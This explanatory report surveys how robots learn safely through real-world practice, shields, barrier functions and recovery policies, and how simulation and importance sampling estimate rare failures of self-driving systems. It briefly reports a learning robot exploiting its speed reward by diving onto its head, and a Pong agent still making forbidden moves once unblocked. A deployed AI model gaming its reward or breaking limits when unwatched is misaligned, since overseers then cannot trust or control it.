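A walking robot can fall and break. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged A1 robot from scratch on five surfaces, including a mattress, a lawn and a deep layer of bark. It learned to walk on each in about 20 minutes. In early experiments, the reward measured speed in the direction the robot's body was facing, and the robot learned to dive forward onto its head. The researchers then changed the reward to measure only speed along the ground.

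The researchers did not train the policy in simulation, but they used a simulator to choose settings such as how far each joint could move. The program that stood the robot up after a fall had been trained partly in simulation for an earlier project.

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained a world model on the robot's own experience. They then trained the policy inside this model, which reduced the trial and error needed in reality. An A1 robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in one hour, though the researchers report only one such run. After another ten minutes, it could withstand light pushes. People moved it whenever it reached the edge of the training area. Within eight hours, the same method taught a robot arm to move 2.5 objects a minute from one bin to another.

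### Practice with a person at the controls

Assembly work needs more precision, and random exploration is unlikely to succeed at it even once. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, therefore began most tasks with 20 to 30 demonstrations, in which a person steered the arm. A person then watched the robot practise and took over if it got stuck or was heading for a state it couldn't recover from. The robot learned from both its own attempts and the human corrections. An image classifier gave the reward, and either a person or a scripted movement reset the scene.

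Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, and fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. On each task, the final policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. Policies that only imitated people succeeded 49.7 percent of the time on average and took almost twice as long per attempt. Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The researchers also tested three of the tasks with less human help. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never completed any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted a memory card in 48 percent of trials and flipped an object in a pan every time, but never fitted a car dashboard. Newer methods still rely on people. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), training on each of five tasks begins with 20 demonstrations and continues with human corrections.

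### Improving robots that already have some skill

Several recent projects start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model has already learned from many demonstrations, so practice only has to make it more reliable.

$\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ (2025) describes a model that improved at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. A second network estimates how many steps remain until the task is done, so the system can judge whether an action brought the robot closer to success than expected. The model trains on actions labeled better or worse on this basis, then runs with the label set to "better". For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts per round without corrections, and the success rate passed 90 percent after one round. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 unaided attempts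 and 360 with human corrections. The final model succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on most tasks, and practice on real robots roughly halved the failure rate on the harder ones. People still had to judge the results, reset the scenes and sometimes intervene.

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the movements it proposes. After at most a few hours of practice, the success rate at inserting a screw rose from 20 to 65 percent. Training penalizes adjustments that stray far from the large model's proposals, which keeps exploration close to behaviour people have demonstrated.

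A fleet of robots can collect experience faster than a single robot. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots pooled their attempts and human corrections, and one policy reached an average success rate of 95 percent across eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots, and used no human corrections once the policy had some skill. Its system trains only on actions from successful attempts and gives extra weight to moments that resemble the seconds before a failure.

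In one working day, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at packing a phone and its accessories into a box. The success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, measured on two robots that had not contributed data. The robots logged 660 robot-hours that day, nearly as many as Kalashnikov and colleagues had collected in four months. Operators labelled every outcome, reset every scene and watched for danger. Twenty-two of the robots had a total of 30 faults, mostly in computers and networks, though nine began in hardware such as joints and batteries. When only eight robots contributed data, practice left the policy worse at packing phones than it had been at the start.

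### Limits, takeovers and recovery

The simplest protection is to limit what the robot can do. Smith and colleagues kept each joint within a fixed range around a standing pose and ended an attempt when the body tilted more than 30 degrees. The joint limits also helped the robot learn, since it made no progress without them in their simulator. Wu and colleagues filtered out rapid changes in motor commands and let their robot arm move up and down only while it held an object.

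Luo and colleagues used a controller that pulls the arm towards a target position like a spring, and capped how far the target could be from the arm. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a cap of 1 cm, for example, the spring can pull with at most 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, whatever the policy commands. Engineers can set such limits without a model of the task, but they must know which forces and positions are harmless. The limits also don't rule out a fall, which can result from a series of individually harmless movements.

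Human takeover works when a person can recognize the danger, react in time and do better than the policy. An A1 that chooses 20 actions a second takes ten more before someone with a half-second reaction time can intervene. Corrections would have been impractical when Luo and colleagues' robot used a whip to knock a block out of a tower, so they didn't attempt any. A person's attention is also limited. An earlier training stage in *Learning from Fleet Experience* used human corrections, and its gains on the three hardest tasks levelled off or reversed as the fleet grew. The paper suggests the operators may have had too many robots to watch.

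A recovery policy can react faster than a person. It is a second policy, trained only to get the robot out of trouble, and it needs a detector to tell it when to take over. The detector can be a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. For an action *a* in state *s*, it learns

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right],$$

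where *c* is 1 at the moment of failure and 0 otherwise, and the attempt ends when the robot fails. If the discount factor γ is close to 1, the result is close to the probability of eventual failure. The system might hand over control whenever this exceeds 5 percent.

To be useful, the critic must detect danger while recovery is still possible, and the recovery policy must work from whatever state the robot is in when it takes over. The critic normally learns to detect danger from examples of failure, which engineers want to avoid collecting on a real robot.

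### Shields and barrier functions

A shield checks every action the policy proposes and replaces any it finds unsafe. It has to consider more than the next state, because a cart one metre from a staircase may be safe at that moment but moving too fast to stop. The shield must therefore allow only actions that leave a safe option open at the next step and at every step after that. To build one, designers need a list of unsafe states and a model of where each action could lead, including the worst case.

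A shield also prevents the policy from learning from the consequences of its mistakes, so removing the shield after training can be dangerous. Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent, for example, still made some forbidden moves once the human stopped blocking them.

A control barrier function applies the same idea to continuous movement. Engineers choose a function *h* that is zero or positive in every state they count as safe. The robot may then take an action *u* in state *x* only if

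$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. The rule lets *h* fall quickly when there is plenty of room and more slowly as the robot approaches the limit. If the inequality always holds, *h* after *t* seconds is at least its starting value times $e^{-\alpha t}$, which never becomes negative.

Take a cart that moves towards a wall at speed *v*, a distance *d* away, and can brake at up to *b* metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is *v*²/2*b*, so a suitable function is the distance left over after stopping:

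$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Let *u* be the cart's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Differentiating *h* and rearranging the inequality gives

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the cart moves at 2 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and has α set to 1 per second. It needs half a metre to stop.

| Distance to wall | Room left after stopping | Highest acceleration allowed |
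|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.5 m | +1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | −3 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² |

At 3 metres, the policy can still speed up gently. At 1 metre, a command to keep going becomes a command to brake at 3 metres per second squared, the closest action that satisfies the rule. At half a metre, only full braking is allowed.

The guarantee holds only if the figure for the brakes is accurate. If a wet floor halves their strength, a cart travelling at 2 metres per second, half a metre from the wall, would hit it at about 1.4 metres per second. The calculation also assumes continuous control and exact measurements. A cart that receives 20 commands a second travels 10 cm between them at this speed, so engineers have to add a margin. They also have to know where the wall is, and an estimate from camera images may be wrong.

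### Expanding a known safe set

Some Bayesian methods start from a few settings known to be safe and gradually test others nearby. A statistical model, often a Gaussian process, uses the results so far to predict how safe each untested setting is and how uncertain that prediction is. The robot tries a setting *x* only if

$$\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x) \ge 0,$$

where μ is the predicted safety margin, σ is the uncertainty as a standard deviation, and β determines how cautious the method is.

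Suppose a delivery robot must take a corner without tipping over, and its safety margin is the percentage of its weight that rests on the inside wheels. Engineers know that 1 metre per second is safe. At 1.2 metres per second, the model predicts a margin of 32 with a standard deviation of 8. With β set to 2, the cautious estimate is two standard deviations below the prediction, or 16. This is above zero, so the robot is allowed to try that speed. At 1.5 metres per second, the prediction is 20 with a standard deviation of 15, so the cautious estimate is −10 and the robot is not allowed to try. If the test at 1.2 goes as predicted, the standard deviation at 1.5 might shrink to 6. The cautious estimate would then rise to 8, and the robot could try the higher speed.

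This method needs a safe starting point, a sensor that shows how close the robot is to failure, and a sound assumption about how abruptly safety can change between settings. It would miss a sudden patch of ice. It works best with only a few settings, and the grasping network of Kalashnikov and colleagues had 1.2 million parameters, far too many to explore one cautious step at a time.

### Learning about danger in simulation first

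A simulator can supply as many failures as safety critics and recovery policies need for training, so both methods suit the 2016 proposal to learn about danger in simulation first.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) first trains recovery controllers in simulation or in a controlled rig. These controllers then step in while a new policy learns to walk or run. The paper counts falls at both stages. Training the controllers took 199 falls for HalfCheetah (a standard simulated two-legged runner), 21,425 for Ant (a simulated four-legged body), and 5,798 for the Go1 (a four-legged robot).

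To see whether this is worthwhile, let *B* be the number of falls in ordinary training without a recovery controller, *T* the number when the controller steps in, and *P* the number spent on training the controller. If *n* policies share the same controller, the number of falls per policy shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{B}{T + P/n}.$$

If all the controller's falls, up to the version used, are counted against a single policy, the factor is 21.3 for HalfCheetah but only 2.0 for Ant and 2.8 for the Go1. When 40 policies share a controller, the factors rise to 200, 29 and 18. Most of the remaining falls in the single-policy count for Ant and the Go1 therefore happen before the new policy starts learning, in a setting where they do little harm. This is the outcome intended in the 2016 proposal, provided that the controller works where the new policy learns.

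HalfCheetah and Ant exist only in simulators, so results on them can't show whether a recovery controller still works when moved to a real robot. Zhang and colleagues also moved their cautious agents only between simulators. As and colleagues tested cautious policies on two real robots, but only after the policies had finished learning in simulation. None of these experiments shows whether learning about danger in a simulator reduces a robot's accidents when it later explores the real world.

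A recovery policy acts just before a fall or a crash, where a simulator is hardest to check. In the cart example, engineers can still use a simulator to find out that braking strength determines whether the cart hits the wall, even if the simulator has the wrong value for that strength. They could begin with a pessimistic value of 2 metres per second squared, which doubles the stopping distance to a metre, then measure the real brakes at low speed and relax that assumption as the evidence allows. The cart would be slow at first, but it wouldn't have to hit anything for them to learn how well it brakes. This approach would not protect the cart from a danger missing from the simulator, such as a glass door its sensors can't detect.

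### When real practice is the better choice

Real practice has a clear advantage when contact is hard to simulate and mistakes do little harm. A timing belt bends unpredictably, and Luo and colleagues considered the physics of their whip intractably complex, yet the robot learned to use the whip in an hour and a quarter by practising with the real one. However, someone has to prepare the workspace and often stay beside it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, also point out that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

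Learning to walk can be as fast in the real world as in simulation. Smith and colleagues note that an earlier team also trained a four-legged robot in 20 minutes, using 80 hours of simulated experience collected in parallel. Their own robot needed far less experience, but it learned each surface separately. Kumar and colleagues trained a single policy that could adapt to many surfaces, using the equivalent of about 4.5 months of simulated experience, which took a day to compute. A team that needs a robot to walk on one unusual surface might reasonably train it there, while a manufacturer whose robots must work everywhere would probably start in a simulator.

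Simulation is still the better choice for tasks that need enormous amounts of experience. Akkaya and colleagues' policy for the Rubik's Cube used about 13,000 years of simulated practice, which would take 96 real robots 135 years of continuous work. Starting with demonstrations or a pretrained model can reduce the practice needed, but only for tasks that people can demonstrate or that resemble those the model was trained on.

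The severity of the worst possible mistake matters more than the average severity. Dropping a phone is acceptable while a robot learns to pack boxes, but a robot that could injure a bystander or a helicopter that could crash should not explore freely in the real world, however quickly it learns. A long record of successful practice cannot rule out such an accident. An accident that happens on average once in 100,000 attempts would have had only about a 9 percent chance of occurring during the 96-robot fleet's day of 9,834 attempts.

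## How is simulation used to find rare and dangerous failures?

Engineers can search for rare failures in a simulator by making conditions as difficult as possible for the machine they are testing. Such searches have found collisions that thousands of ordinary runs missed. If engineers correct for the added difficulty, they can also use these runs to estimate how often failures would happen in ordinary conditions. These estimates are less reliable than the searches because they depend on the simulator's assumptions about how often dangerous situations arise.

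### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 such trials, the rate could still be 3 in 1,000.

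Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to compare injury rates.

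Simulation removes the danger and lets many computers work at once, but it doesn't change the statistics. If a program simply runs the simulator *n* times and counts failures, the standard error of its estimate, as a fraction of the true rate, is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Plain random sampling needs about 100 million runs to estimate a probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10 percent. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) took 26 hours to simulate 2,000 runs of a self-driving truck. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at their quoted computing price. A large company could afford that once, but hardly for every manoeuvre and every software update.

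### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing treats the search for failures as a reinforcement learning problem in which the agent controls the surroundings instead of the machine. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft might collide. In their simulator, chance determined how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow, and the agent took over those choices. Its reward was

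$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near-collision,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step *t*, such as a sudden turn, and *p* is the probability the simulator assigns it in state $s_t$. $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and *d* is the smallest distance between the aircraft. A near-collision means they came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

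The distance term lets the agent learn from near misses before it has caused any failures. The logarithms steer the agent toward likely failures, since almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so once the agent can cause a near-collision, it gets the most reward by finding the most likely way to do so.

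Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Plain sampling, given equal computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found none. In one failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilots took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb began climbing from below the other. With three aircraft, conflicting coordination messages sometimes caused ACAS X to give all three the same climb rate to follow. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

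Other failures were less informative. In some, one of two aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated up or down towards the other as they were about to pass. The researchers considered this even less likely in reality than in their simulator. The real system alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it gives instructions, but the simulator did not model how pilots would respond to those alerts. Unsuccessful searches are also hard to interpret, because in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters a near-collision may have been impossible or the agent may have failed to find one.

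Warner and colleagues tried the method on commercial truck-driving software, which is much harder to crash than the simple driver models in most earlier studies. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the agent added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, a result still consistent with a collision rate of 0.15 percent. The trained agent caused collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. That figure measures the agent's skill at causing crashes and is not a good estimate of how often the truck would crash on a real road.

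The agent's collisions also resembled each other and depended on very unlikely errors, so the researchers tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the error patterns that brought the truck closest to a crash. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more likely and more varied than the agent's. In four of them, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough. The researchers attributed the other five to faults in the driving software, which its developers can fix.

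### From a failure to a failure rate

A single collision can show developers what to fix, but to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough, they also need to know how often it would collide. Adaptive stress testing assigns a probability density to each failure it finds, but that density applies to only one exact sequence of movements. The failure rate combines the probabilities of all the sequences that end in failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that failure searches usually cover only a limited part of these sequences.

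Plain sampling works when failures are common enough. Lee and colleagues cite a set of 75 million simulated encounters in which ACAS X had a near-collision rate of 3.6 per 10,000, about 17 percent below that of the system it was designed to replace. For much rarer failures, engineers can use importance sampling, which makes dangerous situations common in the simulator and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. The estimate is

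$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i,$$

where $x_i$ describes the conditions in run *i*, and $c_i$ is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The probability of those conditions is $p(x_i)$ in ordinary use and $q(x_i)$ in the test.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road on one simulated drive in 1,000, and the car hits one in 1,000 of those pedestrians and has no other collisions. The collision rate is then one per million drives. To see more collisions, an engineer makes a pedestrian step out on half of all test drives, then weights each collision by the original probability of a pedestrian divided by the new one, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 200,000 runs, the car hits about 100 pedestrians. The unweighted rate is 500 times too high, but the weighted estimate is 100 × 0.002/200,000, or one per million. Its standard error is about 10 percent, and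 plain sampling needs 100 million runs to be that precise.

The method works only if the test has some chance of producing every situation in which a failure can occur. If the engineer made a pedestrian step out on every drive, the test would miss any collision that happens only on an empty road. The same mathematics applies to software that generates text. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate the probability of language-model outputs as rare as one in a billion.

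### Learning from weaker agents

Importance sampling needs a good guess about which situations are dangerous, which is hard to learn from an agent that almost never fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used fewer than 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stay standing. The trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough falls to learn from would have taken longer than the training.

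They instead used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was worse. They trained a neural network on these to predict the probability of failure, *f*(*x*), from a starting condition *x*, such as the humanoid's initial pose or the shape of a track for a simulated car. To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, it draws conditions at random, keeps each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and corrects for this selection with importance weights.

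| Task | Episodes to find a failure: plain sampling | Episodes to find a failure: with predictor | Episodes to estimate the rate: plain sampling | Episodes to estimate the rate: with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of about 200 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid, but it reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34. A search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. An estimate counted as successful if it had a 95 percent chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate.

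When a test neglects some kinds of failure, a single run usually underestimates the failure rate, even though the weighting makes the estimate correct on average. Suppose the car in the pedestrian example also crashes on an empty road once per million drives, which doubles its true collision rate to two per million. Only 100,000 of the 200,000 test drives have no pedestrian, so about nine times in ten the test includes no such crash and the estimate stays near one per million. When one such crash does occur, its weight of almost 2 raises the estimate to about 11 per million.

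The method of Uesato and colleagues assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways, though they acknowledged that this need not be true. Rerunning the situations in which the agent had failed during training was less reliable than their method. One humanoid had learned to handle all of those situations but still fell in others.

### Traffic trained to be dangerous

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) extended importance sampling to continuous traffic. Every nearby car can brake, accelerate or change lanes many times in a drive, and most of these choices do not affect safety. The researchers therefore had the surrounding cars imitate recorded human driving most of the time. A neural network learned when the most threatening car should make a hostile manoeuvre, and with what probability. The researchers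 trained it only on moments when a crash could soon follow, which excluded more than 99 percent of the time steps.

The weight for a whole drive is the product of the ratios at each moment:

$$W = \prod_{k=0}^{T} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $s_k$ contains the vehicles' positions and speeds and $u_k$ the manoeuvres of the surrounding cars. Whenever those cars drive naturally, the ratio is 1. This matters because a product of hundreds of uneven ratios could be huge for a few drives and almost zero for the rest, which would make the estimate useless.

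On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the test car crashed in 0.32 percent of runs in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times its rate in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the rate of each type of crash matched the rate from 234 million ordinary runs, within the experiment's precision. The method needed an average of 91,000 runs to reach the same precision as 190 million ordinary runs, about 2,100 times fewer. When the researchers collected training data with the same network they were training, crashes became more and more frequent during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low.

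The researchers then drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. They reached their target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. If the virtual traffic had behaved normally, each track would have required more than 20 million tests.

The agreement with ordinary simulation is strong evidence that the weighting works, but the study did not compare its estimates with crashes on public roads. It used recordings of real drivers to build the simulated traffic, which is different from checking the simulator's results against reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) applies the same distinction in its survey of the field. Feng and colleagues also varied only the surrounding vehicles and the road layout, so their rates do not cover failures with other causes, such as bad weather.

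### More runs of the wrong simulator

In importance sampling, the simulator's designers supply the ordinary probability *p*(*x*). In the pedestrian example, they assumed that someone steps out on one drive in 1,000. If the real figure is one in 200, the true collision rate is five per million drives, but the estimate still approaches one per million.

| Test drives | Estimate per million drives | 95 percent interval | True rate |
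|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 20,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.98 to 1.02 | 5.0 |

The confidence interval for a simulated failure rate accounts only for the randomness of the runs, not for errors in the simulator. If the simulator is inaccurate, using a hundred times more computing makes the interval ten times narrower but does not correct the estimate.

Engineers who discover the error can correct it without new runs by replacing 0.001 with 0.005 in the weights. The original 200,000 runs then give an estimate of five per million. But the engineers have to observe real pedestrians to discover the error. New weights also can't make up for behaviour that the simulator lacks. If real pedestrians sometimes stop halfway across and simulated ones never do, none of the runs shows how the car would respond.

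Warner and colleagues assumed sensor errors as large as a safety specification would permit, instead of estimating how often errors really occur. They reasoned that a sensor that meets the specification should do at least that well. This approach suits a search for weaknesses, but it can't be used to estimate the truck's actual collision rate.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search for failures can exploit a simulator's mistakes, just as training can. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two.

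Their remedy is to run each test in two simulators during the search and favour roads on which both show a failure. They counted a failure as valid if it occurred in all three simulators. By that standard, 47 percent of failures from single-simulator searches were valid, compared with 70 percent from paired searches. Agreement between simulators is useful evidence that a failure is real, but simulators can share an error, and a failure that appears in only one may be real if that simulator is the most accurate. *SimFusion* (2026) describes a filter that takes less computation, which finds failures in a crude simulator and then repeats them in a more detailed one.

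Engineers can also repeat selected simulated tests with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed virtual copy of a test track in California. In their scenario, a car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and went on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated, then repeated selected cases on the track with a dummy. Of the repeated cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3 percent were also safe on the track.

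The remaining 6.7 percent, which looked safe in simulation but were dangerous on the track, matter more for safety than the false alarms. A false alarm wastes a track test, but engineers have no particular reason to retest a case that looked safe. Filters that start from simulated failures can't find these missed dangers. Fremont and colleagues found some only because they also ran track tests of cases that were safe in simulation.

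Even a realistic failure may not be the tested car's fault. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that a well-known driving benchmark, the CARLA Leaderboard, counts many failures that the tested car did not cause. The paper also describes a set of 52 test scenarios of which only four were distinct, because the other 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect the car's driving. A count of failures from such tests could exaggerate both the danger and how thoroughly the tests searched for failures.

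### Replayed trips and generated scenes

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, uses simulation to find failures and estimate collision rates. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes "simulated deployments", in which new software drives through recorded trips. Engineers estimate how many collisions the software would have had and compare the rate with human drivers' rate. The replays also reveal situations that an older version handled correctly and the new one does not. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), engineers review difficult cases from these replays and from road tests, and use them to expand a database of test scenarios.

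A recording can't show how other people would have reacted if the car had driven differently. Waymo faces this problem when a test driver takes control and engineers later simulate what the car would have done alone. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened on the road even if the driver had not taken control.

Recordings also contain few extreme events. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents a model that generates matching camera images and laser-scanner data for scenes such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road. Simulators that reconstruct a recorded street often show visual faults when the car goes too far from the recorded route, but Waymo's model can fill in what the cameras never captured. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a similar model that generates images in real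 time as the driving software acts. The movements of other road users can come from a recording, in which case the images respond to the car's driving but the surrounding traffic does not.

Generated scenes make failures easier to find but do not show how often they would occur. If a car handles an elephant badly, estimating how often that would happen with importance sampling still requires the probability of meeting an elephant, which the video model doesn't supply. Waymo's announcement also gives no measure of how closely the generated scenes match reality.

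Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company trains its cars partly through reinforcement learning in simulation, but that "no amount of simulation" can replicate what the cars encounter when driving without a human. By February 2026, the cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. That is plenty for comparing injury rates with those of human drivers, but less than the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that the fatality rate is no higher.

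## How do systems move from simulation to supervised use in the real world?

Self-driving cars usually move from simulation to a closed track, then to public roads with a safety driver who can take over, and finally to limited service without one. Developers may also run the software in shadow mode, where it receives live sensor data but doesn't control the car. Each stage adds something the previous one lacked, but hazards can still go undetected through all of them. In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes after years of step-by-step freeway testing. Developers of software agents can use similar stages, though a bad update can reach many more agents than cars, and much faster.

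### Who takes the risk at each stage

| Stage | What developers learn | Who bears the risk | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software handles many scenarios, including crashes | Nobody | Few failures, all of them understood |
| Closed track | Whether real brakes, sensors and delays match the simulator | Test staff | Track results agree with simulated ones |
| Shadow mode | What the software detects and would do in real traffic | Nobody, beyond the risk of an ordinary drive | Accurate detection, few unexplained disagreements with the driver |
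| Safety driver | How other people respond to the car | The safety driver, passengers and other road users | Few takeovers that prevented a crash |
| Limited driverless service | How often the car crashes without help | Passengers and other road users | Crash rates below those of human drivers |

In practice these stages overlap, and developers repeat the early ones for new software versions. On a track, engineers can replay simulated scenarios with a real car and a dummy pedestrian, as Fremont and colleagues did, and see where the results differ from the simulation. But everyone on the track is following a script, so engineers learn little about how drivers who don't know about the test would behave.

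A safety driver makes it possible to test self-driving cars on public roads, but the protection depends on the driver's attention. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to react. Attention also tends to fade as the software improves, because the driver has less to do. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. People who supervise robots as they learn face the same problem, usually with less at stake.

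Waymo's freeway service went through most of these stages. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) reports that by January 2024 the company's autonomous trucks and cars had driven millions of miles on freeways with a specialist aboard. The next step was for employees in Phoenix to ride without one. These employees could choose whether to take part, but the drivers around them could not. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced freeway trips for a growing number of public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

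Other companies were more cautious or further behind. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Tesla still had a human monitor in the driver's seat for highway rides in Austin, and that the Chinese company WeRide used safety drivers on highways in Abu Dhabi.

Driverless cars can still get some human help. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) describes a remote team that can confirm what the car has detected and give it more information, while the software does all the driving. This helps when the car has stopped because the software can't determine how to proceed, but it is less useful when the car is moving fast and the software makes a wrong decision with high confidence.

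### What shadow mode leaves out

In shadow mode, a person or an older version of the software drives. The new version receives the same camera images and other sensor data, and a computer records what the new version would have done. Engineers then review the moments when its choice differed from the driver's. Either may have been right, so a disagreement alone doesn't show that the new version made a mistake.

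Running the software on recordings of real drives is a strong test of detection and prediction. If the software predicts that a cyclist will turn left, the recording shows two seconds later whether she did. The recordings also include glare, dirty lenses and odd vehicles that nobody thought to simulate. They are a much weaker test of decisions, because the other road users were responding to what the car actually did, not to what the software would have done.

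Suppose a car follows a truck at 20 metres per second. The human driver stays behind the truck, but the software in shadow mode would move into the left lane, where another car is 30 metres behind and travelling at 28 metres per second. That car goes past without slowing down. If engineers add the software's lane change to the recording, the two cars collide in just under four seconds.

The collision may be false, because the other driver had no reason to brake in the recording. A driver who reacted within a second would have had 22 metres left to slow down by 8 metres per second, which requires only gentle braking, at about 1.5 metres per second squared. A driver looking at a phone might have hit the car, and an impatient one might have sped up to close the gap. The recording doesn't show which would have happened. Engineers can replace the recorded driver with a simulated one that reacts,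 but the result then depends on how well they have modelled drivers.

The recording also doesn't show what the software would have done after changing lanes. Once in the left lane, it might have had to choose between speeding up and moving back. In shadow mode, the human driver stays behind the truck, so the next image comes from there regardless of what the software chose. The human driver in effect corrects each of the software's mistakes before its next decision.

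This can hide errors that build on one another. Let ε be the probability of a wrong decision when the car is where a competent driver would have put it. Over *T* decisions, shadow mode records an average of ε*T* wrong ones. If the software were driving, one mistake could, at worst, lead to a situation in which every later decision was also wrong. The average number of wrong decisions could then reach

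$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2},$$

where the approximation holds when ε*T* is small. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 decisions, shadow mode would record 0.1 wrong decisions on average, whereas the software in control could make about 48. Most driving errors are recoverable, so the real number should be far lower. But shadow mode provides no evidence about how well the software recovers, which is one reason to test it next with a safety driver.

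### Combining the evidence

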